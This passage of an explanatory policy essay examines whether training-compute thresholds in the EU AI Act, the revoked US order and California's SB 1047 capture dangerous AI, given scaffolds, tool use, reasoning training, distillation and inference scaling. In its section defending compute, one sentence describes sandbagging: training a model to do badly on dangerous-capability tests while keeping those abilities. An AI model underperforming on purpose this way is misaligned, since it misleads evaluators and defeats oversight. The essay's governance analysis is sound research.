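# Training-compute thresholds for dangerous AI, and what they miss about scaffolding and tool use

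## What training compute measures and what a scaffold adds

A compute threshold is a legal rule that subjects an AI model to extra oversight once the computation used to train it passes a set amount. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, set it at 10^26. Lawmakers wanted to cover the few models that might help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and to leave most other developers alone. Under the EU Act, a general-purpose model above the threshold normally counts as a systemic-risk model, so its developer has additional testing, reporting and security duties.

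A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued for using it as a measure partly for that reason, but they also called it a "very crude proxy for risk". It is crude partly because it leaves out the software that people often run a model inside, known as a scaffold or harness, which gives the model tools, keeps its notes and lets it try again.

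### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s instead measures a chip's speed, in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that one NVIDIA A100, an AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its peak speed. At that rate, the chip would take about a thousand years to reach 10^25.

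There are two ways to estimate the total, and the first starts from the model. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Passing one token forward through the model takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then has to work backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the backward pass takes twice as many operations because each layer needs one calculation for its own parameters and a second for the error that passes back to the layer before it.

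training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Two trillion more tokens would put it over the threshold. The formula counts only active parameters, which matters for mixture-of-experts models because they send each token through only some of their parts. If our model used a fifth of its parameters for each token, training on the same text would take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

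The second estimate starts from the hardware.

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that they achieve in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, puts the typical figure for large training runs at 30–50%. At 40% utilization, 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, would train the example model in a little over 26 days. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates would still have to guess the utilization. *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's research service, gives 20% to 60% as the realistic range for language models. The outsider's estimate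 of the total could therefore be anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.35 × 10^25 operations, which could put the model on either side of the threshold.

When developers disclose enough to apply both methods, the results agree fairly well. Erben and colleagues compared the two for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The European Commission's guidelines for developers (2025) accept either method with an error margin of 30%, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10^24 for a run that took 1.1 × 10^25. I would not make much of this, because models differ in training compute by factors of ten and a hundred, and an error of that size matters only for the few close to the threshold.

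Definitions differ on which operations count toward the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on bulk text, because the research linking compute to performance rests on that phase. The EU also counts later training. The Commission's guidelines even include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. But when a developer distills a model by training it on the outputs of a stronger "parent" model, the guidelines leave out the compute used to train the parent. The distilled model can therefore inherit abilities while most of the compute behind them is counted only in the parent's total.

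### Why more compute has tended to mean more capability

Scaling laws are the empirical basis for compute thresholds. They relate training compute to loss, which measures a model's errors when it predicts text. As developers increase parameters, data and compute together, loss falls along a curve smooth enough to forecast the loss of a large run from several small ones.

Loss predicts useful ability less reliably than compute predicts loss. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Its early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which hides gradual progress. They may be right, but a nearly correct sum is no use to someone who needs the exact answer. Whether ability leads to harm depends on who uses the model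 and how well the targets defend themselves. Heim and Koessler describe the case for thresholds as a chain of imperfect correlations: compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk.

The chain holds best within one family of models, where a developer uses the same recipe at several sizes. Across families, compute still correlates with test scores but predicts them less well, according to Epoch AI. One reason is that the formula contains only the product of parameters and tokens. A model with 50 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens also comes to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but it may not match the 100-billion-parameter model in ability. In the Commission's worked examples, a language model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, well above the 7.5 × 10^22 for another with 3.8 billion.

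The formula also has no term for the quality of the text or how well the model is trained. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as the original training. They caution that small models still seem less flexible than large ones across different kinds of problem, so a gain on one test doesn't show that they match large models in general. Algorithms also improve over time, so the same amount of compute can produce a more capable model. According to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, these improvements have contributed as much to language models as doubling the training compute every nine months would.

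So a high training-compute count is good evidence that a model is among the most advanced of its generation, but much weaker evidence of what that model can do. Erben and colleagues conclude that regulators should use thresholds to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, and should not expect a fixed number of FLOP to correspond to a fixed level of ability.

### The parts of a scaffold

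A bare model answers a prompt without tools, outside memory or a program directing it. A scaffold is a program that calls the model in a loop. It sends the model a task and a list of permitted actions, and the model writes out the next action. The scaffold then carries out that action, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. People usually call the combination an agent.

The loop is useful because the model can use tools. A model without tools can write a program but cannot test it. With a command line, it can run the program, read the error message and correct the mistake. Other common tools are web browsers, search engines and software for analysing code.

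A scaffold also provides memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and it keeps nothing between calls, so the program has to resend whatever the model still needs. On a task of several hundred steps, the model would lose its early findings. The scaffold therefore saves notes, files or summaries and puts the relevant ones into later prompts.

Orchestration divides the work among several calls or agents and combines the results. One call might write a plan, twenty others might examine different parts of a large program, and another might compare what they found. The calls can go to different models, with a cheap one doing the broad search and a more capable one handling the few difficult steps.

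Repeated attempts are the simplest part of a scaffold and the easiest to quantify. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Assuming independence can overstate the chance of success, because a model that lacks necessary knowledge may fail all 50 attempts for the same reason.

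One success in 50 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell it from the 49 failures, so scaffolds include a verification step that tests an output, by running it or by a second review, before accepting it. The benefit of repeated attempts depends heavily on how reliable this test is and how easy it is to run. Offensive security is often well suited to such testing, since an attack on a test machine either gains access or does not. There is no comparable test for a strategy memo, and a second model reviewing it may make the same errors as the first.

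Building a scaffold adds nothing to training compute because it doesn't change the model's parameters. Running it uses inference compute, the operations a trained model performs when it runs. At two operations per parameter per token, 50 attempts of a million tokens each with the 100-billion-parameter model take about 10^19 FLOP, roughly a millionth of its training compute. Using far more inference compute wouldn't change the model's legal position either, as long as the law counts only training. But if a developer records the agent's work and trains the model on it, that training counts. Under the Commission's guidelines, so does the computation that produced the records if they are private.

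Erben and colleagues accept this gap in their own proposal, which leaves out techniques that don't change a model's parameters. They argue that an ensemble, in which software chooses among several models' answers, typically has no abilities beyond those of its members. This is plausible for ensembles but applies less easily to tools, because an agent that runs code and reads the result has information it couldn't get by choosing among answers. How much this adds to an agent's abilities has to be measured, and researchers have measured it most closely for cyber agents.

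### Dangerous models, dangerous systems

Heim and Koessler use "model" for the trained parameters and source code, and "system" for everything beyond them, such as the interface and calls to other models. They note that there is no agreement on where one ends and the other begins. The distinction matters when judging danger. If a bare model can give a novice reliable instructions for making a weapon, the danger lies in the model, and every system built on it can give those instructions too unless something blocks them. Another model may fail at a long cyberattack alone but complete it inside a good scaffold. In that case the danger lies in the system, and the same parameters may be harmless in a homework helper.

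A model's developer may know nothing about a dangerous system built on it, particularly if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its parameters. CERRE (2025), a European regulation think tank, points out that many products now combine several models and services, whereas the AI Act assumes a fairly direct chain from model to system to deployer. The European Commission acknowledges in its questions and answers on the Act that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding".

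A regulator classifying a model can still assess whether someone with realistic resources could build a dangerous system on it. This requires elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance the model can give in a test. Testing with a poor scaffold understates what the model can do, and a better scaffold next year may overturn a reassuring result without any change to the model.

A compute threshold is a classifier that sorts models by a single number. It can miss a dangerous system (a false negative) or catch a harmless one (a false positive), and moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Suppose the model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP becomes dangerous inside a good scaffold. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would catch it, along with every other model in between, however harmless. Erben and colleagues warn that a drastic reduction would overwhelm regulators without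 reliably finding the most capable models, and they recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26. That would exempt many older models, but it would not catch any dangerous model that the current threshold misses.

Because compute is a crude measure, Heim and Koessler propose using it only as a first filter. Models above the compute threshold would then face a capability threshold, a level of tested ability, such as completing a cyberattack unaided, above which stronger safeguards apply. This handles false positives fairly well, since a harmless model can pass its tests and escape the heavier duties. It does much less about false negatives, because the filter exempts models below the compute threshold from testing. As Erben and colleagues stress, the EU Act does allow the Commission to designate such a model individually. But the Commission first needs some reason to suspect the model, and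 that reason will usually come from a test of what it can do. The case for compute thresholds therefore depends on how many dangerous systems can run on models below the threshold, and on whether a rule based on tested ability would catch them without including too many harmless ones.

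## 2023 to 2024: compute thresholds enter the law

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo and co-authors, calls it "the first living example of a compute threshold". The order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as gene and protein sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

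Companies above either threshold had to tell the government about training they had planned or begun, explain how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous or unwanted behaviour. The order did not require red-teaming, but Heim and Koessler thought the reporting duty would push companies to do it, because a developer with no results to share would look irresponsible.

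The general threshold was meant for future models. It was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it. The biological threshold was within reach much sooner. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) pointed out that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, exceeded it by a factor of six, and saw no clear sign that such models were riskier than earlier ones. The biological threshold also covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data, so a developer could keep that data just under half of the total and face only the general threshold of 10^26. Galactica-120B, a science model, can work with biological sequences although they were not the main part of its training data.

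Both thresholds were interim, and the Secretary of Commerce was supposed to update them regularly. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order when he took office four months later. In a second order, he called for a review of the actions taken under the revoked order.

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, used the same 10^26 threshold. An amendment limited the bill to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further for a new purpose) with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. A model fine-tuned with less compute would have been a "covered model derivative" of the original.

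The bill's cost condition could have mattered more than its compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, optimistically assuming that an H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour. At that price, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to meet both conditions. The number of operations a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so the bill's effective threshold would have kept rising, even as better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given ability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

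### Article 51 and Annex XIII

The European Parliament and Council adopted the AI Act in June 2024. Its classification of systemic-risk models starts from "high impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition compares models with one another and sets no fixed level of danger. Heim and Koessler take "most advanced" to mean the leading models at any given time, in which case the Commission would have to move the compute threshold as those models advance.

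The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which has the text as of 27 July 2026, gives two conditions, either of which is enough. A model may have high impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", or the Commission may decide that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The 10^25 figure appears only in the article's next paragraph, as grounds for presuming that a model meets the first condition.

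The Act therefore treats training compute as evidence of capability. A model trained with less than 10^25 operations would still meet the first condition if benchmarks showed that it matched the best models. But the Act doesn't define "appropriate" tools, so compute is the easiest part of the test to apply. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that training one costs tens of millions of euros. Unlike the American threshold, the EU threshold applied to models already in use. By July 2024 one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially passed it, and outside estimates also put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra above it.

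A provider, the Act's term for the company that puts a model on the market, can contest the presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider, and if its arguments fall short, the model stays classified as presenting systemic risk. A company that knows its training run will pass 10^25 may have to notify the Commission before the run ends, when it has no finished model to test in support of its arguments.

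The Commission can also designate a model that its provider has not notified, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Models below the compute threshold are designated this way. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and its number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

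Point (e), which covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, is the criterion that bears on scaffolds. It includes the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to", a phrase that also appears in Recital 111 of the Act's explanatory preamble. In its guidance on AI agents, the European Commission states that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation.

So the Act takes account of tools, but it is unclear how far this reaches. The annex gives its criteria no weights, and the phrase "the tools it has access to" fits a search engine built in by the provider better than it fits a harness that a stranger later builds around downloaded parameters. Designation would also put the duties on the model's provider, who may have had nothing to do with the harness. The Commission must still find the model equivalent to the most advanced ones in capabilities or impact.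 A model trained with little compute that is dangerous in one good scaffold but mediocre at everything else might not qualify on capabilities. The Commission would then have to rely on "impact", which Heim and Koessler note the Act does not define in this context.

The Commission must also amend the threshold when technical progress requires it. The Act's examples of such progress are algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler think the second example may be a misunderstanding. More efficient chips let more companies afford 10^25 operations, but they don't make a model trained with that many operations more capable.

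### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds by listing six useful properties of training compute. They consider its correlation with capability the most important and the most disputed. They extend the chain from compute to loss to capability to risk by arguing that people use capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so failures do more damage. They accept that compute would become a worse measure if pre-training came to matter less for a model's final abilities, but in 2024 they expected any such change to be gradual.

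They also value compute because it is a single number that a developer can easily calculate. By contrast, developers and researchers use several competing benchmarks even for school mathematics, and they keep replacing them with new ones. A company can tell from its compute whether a law applies to it, but it would be much less sure if the law depended on which test an evaluator picked.

Training compute is also hard to manipulate, because with a given architecture and training method, a developer cannot reduce it without getting a worse model. By contrast, a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test of dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities, a practice called sandbagging.

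Because a developer knows the planned compute in advance, the law can require precautions during training. This matters most for security, since a thief can copy parameters as soon as they exist, before capability tests could justify protecting them. Pistillo and co-authors point out that cloud companies already bill customers by chip-hours, which gives a regulator a way to check a developer's compute figure without seeing its data or model design. Chip-hours put a ceiling on total compute even when utilization is unknown. Checking a capability claim, by contrast, requires access to the model and may require repeating the tests.

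Finally, training with more compute costs more, so a high threshold spares university laboratories and small companies. A threshold of 10^23 operations would have covered only two models in 2017, but more than 200 by the time Pistillo and co-authors wrote.

Most of these properties make compute convenient to administer. Compute is connected to harm only through its correlation with capability, so an exact and verifiable count is of little help if that correlation weakens. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more reversible the duties attached to it should be. In their view, crossing a compute threshold should lead only to notification, testing and a few precautions that the developer can drop if the tests find nothing.

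Other regulators also use thresholds to decide where to look first. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their risks, although a user count does not measure harm. Heim and Koessler approve of the US order because it used its threshold in this way, mainly to require reports. They are less sure about the AI Act because it also requires providers to mitigate systemic risks. They want the codes of practice that spell out the Act's duties to link mitigation to test results.

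They considered a more refined alternative called effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms by estimating how much compute an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. The estimate depends on which kind of performance one measures, and nobody has agreed on that. They advise regulators against using effective compute for now.

Their argument is weakest on improvements made after pre-training. They cite estimates that such improvements can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They suggest a safety buffer of about a factor of ten, but a twentyfold gain would bring a model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations level with an unimproved one at 10^25. They answer that developers of large models use the same techniques, so small models are unlikely to skip several generations and catch up with the leaders. This works if the purpose is to find the most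 advanced models, because gains that everyone gets leave the order more or less unchanged. But a threshold meant to find every model above some fixed level of danger, such as being able to complete a cyberattack, could miss small models that have improved enough to reach that level, even if larger models have improved too.

### Training compute in existing law

Training compute could affect liability even where no statute sets a threshold. Pistillo and co-authors examine how American courts might use it in negligence cases, which depend partly on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Research on scaling laws links more compute to greater capability, so a claimant could argue that the developer of a very large model should have expected serious misuse. If a company had publicly promised to protect its models in proportion to their risk, a court could treat training compute as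 one indication of how much protection the company owed. Breaking that promise could also support a false advertising claim.

The maker of a small model could also use this reasoning to argue that the model's low compute made serious harm hard to foresee. That defence would be much weaker if someone had already published a test showing what the model could do inside a scaffold. This may be one reason to let courts weigh compute as one factor rather than make it a fixed rule, since a court can consider such tests too.

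To keep thresholds up to date, Pistillo and co-authors also suggest that Congress let agencies issue a new threshold first and take comments afterwards, with reviews at set intervals. The usual American procedure of proposing a rule and then collecting comments is slow, and technical definitions that agencies fail to revise can become useless or even harmful. The article also raises the possibility of separate thresholds for compute used after training or when a model runs, but leaves this for further research.

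### The objections and the replies

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (April 2024), policy writer Dean Ball criticized the incentives that thresholds create. He argued that stricter regulation of large American banks does little to stop banks from wanting to grow, but compute is a cost that developers already want to reduce, and a legal threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball expected regulators to face a bad choice. If they kept raising the threshold, it would cover only the largest companies, and smaller ones would soon reach the same abilities with less compute. Leaving it unchanged would eventually bring in much of the industry as costs fell.

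Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who finds a more efficient method has improved the technology rather than evaded the threshold. But a regulator looking for dangerous models has the same problem either way, because the model is below the threshold and can do what models above it do. Ball's argument therefore applies to a filter as well as to a final test. It is stronger against a filter that stays in place for years than against one used to spot a new danger when it first appears. He accepted reporting requirements for companies at the frontier of compute, which made up most of the US order, and mainly objected to using compute to trigger regulation of the models themselves.

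Hooker, who led Cohere's research laboratory, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain to support any fixed compute threshold. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

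These comparisons use model size rather than training compute, and the small models were far below the legal thresholds. A model with 13 billion parameters would need about 128 trillion tokens to reach 10^25. The leaderboard therefore shows small models matching the abilities of earlier, larger models within a couple of years, rather than overtaking the most advanced models of the day. If a dangerous ability spread to small models in the same way, a fixed threshold would catch the first models that had it but miss later, smaller ones.

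Hooker also complained that no government had justified its number. Researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models, and nothing in those laws suggests that a particular danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26. This is a serious objection to using compute as a final test, which requires knowing where the danger begins, but a weaker objection to using it as a filter. An October 2024 article in *Transformer*, "Abandon compute thresholds at your peril", proposed setting the threshold just above the existing generation of models, testing whatever crossed it, and raising it if the tests found nothing. The threshold would then mark the limit of what people had already examined. That is easier to defend, although it depends on new abilities appearing first in the models trained with the most compute. *Transformer* could point out that the leading language models had so far consistently been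 the ones that used the most compute.

Some of her other examples are objections only to using compute as the final test. Two models may have used the same compute even though only one went through safety training. Testing both would reveal the difference, which is why Heim and Koessler want tests after the compute filter.

Her objection about systems is harder to answer. Many products pass a task through several models, and agents with tools outperform the same models without them, but the laws count operations for one model at a time. Adding up the totals would be a poor solution, because three models of 4 × 10^24 operations each would together pass the EU threshold even if two of them only sorted and translated the user's messages. Counting them separately misses whatever the combination adds. Annex XIII partly addresses this by making tools a ground for designation, but the compute filter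 does not account for them.

She proposed replacing the fixed threshold with a moving one that selects the top 5 to 10% of models each year on an index of several measures. The EU sets its poverty-risk line in a similar way, at 60% of median income. A moving threshold would stay current and keep the number of selected models manageable. But a regulator would have to score every model before knowing which ones to examine, which is the work a filter is supposed to avoid. The ranking also wouldn't show whether the models below the cutoff were safe.

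Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) is a primer for policymakers that draws heavily on Hooker's essay, so it adds little independent evidence. Cohere also develops language models and had an interest in the outcome. The primer compares compute to wattage, which does not show how dangerous electricity is unless one also knows whether it feeds a refrigerator or a live wire. This is a sound argument against judging a model's danger by compute alone, because a model that searches historical archives can do far less harm than a similar one that summarises patients' records. It is a weaker argument against using compute to decide which models to test. The primer's warning that developers might limit training compute and improve their models by other means is more relevant there, because such models could escape testing. Its conclusion is milder than its title, since it grants that thresholds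 are not "entirely without merit" and recommends using other measures alongside them.

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom raised several of these complaints. He asked whether a law should depend on a model's cost and number of computations or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more dangerous.

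Biology and chemistry already offered evidence for this. Pistillo and co-authors describe how MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, produced tens of thousands of toxic candidates in under six hours when researchers reversed its purpose. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models. They doubt that compute thresholds suit these tools at all, because data quality matters more and the thresholds would cover too many laboratories. Newsom was right that a filter set at 10^26 would miss such tools. This supports writing separate rules for them, as the US order tried to do with its biological threshold, but it doesn't justify leaving the largest general-purpose models untested.

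A small general-purpose model with a dangerous ability is a harder case, because no separate rule would cover it. If the law were based only on actual risk, not compute, someone would have to test every new model for that risk. *Transformer* objected that this would mean thousands of evaluations of models that nobody seriously suspects, which only the largest companies could afford. The objection is strong against testing every model thoroughly, but it assumes that every test is expensive. A cheap first round of capability tests might serve as a filter too, though in 2024 neither side had shown how well one would work.

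The article suggested adding a clause to cover any model with capabilities similar to those above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 did. It called this "a bit of a fudge", and the AI Act's power of designation is much the same. The article also acknowledged that o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, was evidence of a weaker link between training compute and capability, and it proposed that laws could also count inference compute. But a developer could not report that figure before release, because users decide how long and how often the model runs.

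## 2024 to 2025: more capability from the same training compute

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99% of the operations used to train a language model, according to an analysis by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff. Cumulative training compute was therefore close to the compute used in pre-training, the phase that scaling laws describe. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, weakened the link between training compute and capability. Much of its advantage over earlier models came from an extra phase of training that added little to the total. The rest came from computation during use, which training compute does not include.

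### Reasoning training

Reasoning training relies mainly on reinforcement learning. The developer gives a pre-trained model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training adjusts its parameters to make the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The model gets better at breaking a problem into parts and detecting its own mistakes.

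Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which is o1 set to reason at length. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, they scored 50% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks o1's extra training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have barely changed the scores. These are best guesses, because OpenAI has not published the compute figure or confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the extra training from that of the longer reasoning time.

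During 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the score of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rose from 10% to 71% on a 2024 mathematics competition. That training took about a fifth as much compute as the pre-training.

The EU counts reasoning training toward a model's total compute but gives every operation the same weight. If the model in the earlier example, pre-trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, then had reasoning training that used a tenth as much compute, its total would be 9.9 × 10^24. That is still below the threshold, even if the model improved as much as o1 did. Epoch AI also says that existing rules don't count the compute spent on reward models, which are separate models that score the attempts during reinforcement learning.

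Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, while outperforming it on coding, search and other useful tasks. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that continuing the pattern would take 10^27 operations.

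Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training lets a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training with the new methods give the same result as $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training without them. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a larger model, but that would have required more experiments, training data and time, and its competitors were ahead in coding. The estimate covers only the final training run, and OpenAI's total research and development compute probably went up.

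A regulator ranking OpenAI's models by training compute would thus have put GPT-5, the better model, second. GPT-5 may still have exceeded the EU threshold. Epoch AI notes that most leading models of the period used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, which was at about twice the threshold.

The compute savings may also have been temporary. Reasoning training initially used little compute, but by one estimate developers were increasing it tenfold every four months. At that rate, a phase that began at 1% of pre-training compute would equal pre-training after eight months and noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. More reinforcement learning doesn't always improve capability proportionately. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, observes that xAI's Grok 4 used about 10^26 operations after pre-training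 without seeming much better for it.

### Building on an existing model

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to gain capability while staying below a compute threshold: fine-tuning, using one model to teach another, expanding a model, and running it for longer. It checks each against the Biden order, the AI Act and SB 1047.

A developer with a model just under a threshold could try to stay under it by fine-tuning that model heavily instead of training a larger one from scratch. This would not work under the AI Act, because Recital 111 includes fine-tuning in the cumulative total. SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above 10^26 operations. The Biden order did not mention fine-tuning, although Epoch AI reads the order as covering training after pre-training.

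Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that the United States count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original training compute. They wanted to avoid tracking every small modification; one website at the time listed more than 80,000 altered versions of Meta's Llama models. Their figure comes from a scaling law in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Loss varies by about 1% between runs, so they looked for a 2% drop, which takes (1/0.98)^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4%.

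The cutoff is based on how much ordinary pre-training would produce a detectable change, but reasoning training improves a model far more for the same compute. If Epoch AI is right about o1, the model's extra training would have fallen under the 15% exemption. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite an older method that greatly improved results with 0.1 to 1% of the pre-training compute.

DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its "teacher" model's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos assume savings of up to tenfold. They also cite two related methods with comparable savings, but those experiments used reinforcement-learning agents rather than language models.

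Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation reduces the training compute needed several-fold if the student model has to match its teacher across many subjects, and by much more if it only has to match one narrow ability. Its main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose abilities DeepSeek distilled into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics competition) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
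|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matches its teacher on MATH but scores more than 22 points lower on the science questions. A test in one subject could therefore make a distilled model look much closer to its teacher overall than it is. But a match in a single dangerous ability may be enough to concern a regulator.

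Distillation adds very little to a student model's training compute. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for distillation. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, and generating them with R1 takes about 3 × 10^20. Counting both would add about 10^21 operations to the student's original training, less than a three-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1's own training. The EU's guidelines don't count R1's own training toward the student's total.

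Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a company could exploit this by training a large teacher and releasing only a distilled model below the threshold. They suggest applying the duties to any student whose teacher was above the threshold. A regulator would then have to find out about models that a company uses only internally.

In model expansion, a developer copies a small trained model's parameters into part of a larger model, which then learns faster than one trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this reduces training compute by 20 to 76%. A model that would normally take 10^25 operations to train would then take between 2.4 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24.

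The upper figure comes from DeiT-B, an image model. The same method saved 39% and 60% of the training compute on two small language models, but it may not save as much on a model thousands of times larger. The AI Act probably counts both the original training and the training after expansion, but no counting method can include operations that the developer avoided.

### Trading training for inference

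Researchers knew before o1 that they could compensate for less training by running a model for longer. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, surveyed techniques for doing this, such as having a model reason in steps. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique saves about a factor of ten in training compute. None of the three laws that Pistillo and Villalobos examined counted the inference compute spent on users' requests.

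Ord uses this to argue against relying on training thresholds. A model trained with 10^24 operations, below both the European and American thresholds, might use 10,000 times more inference compute and perform like one trained with 10^27, far above both.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested the argument against public benchmark results. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as a fellow of the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, a research institute that has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. He grouped models by estimated training compute and by the number of tokens they produced on a test, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed about 111,300 tokens over the whole test, while models trained with about 10^24 needed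 1.6 million.

1,600,000 / 111,300 ≈ 14.4 ≈ 10^1.16

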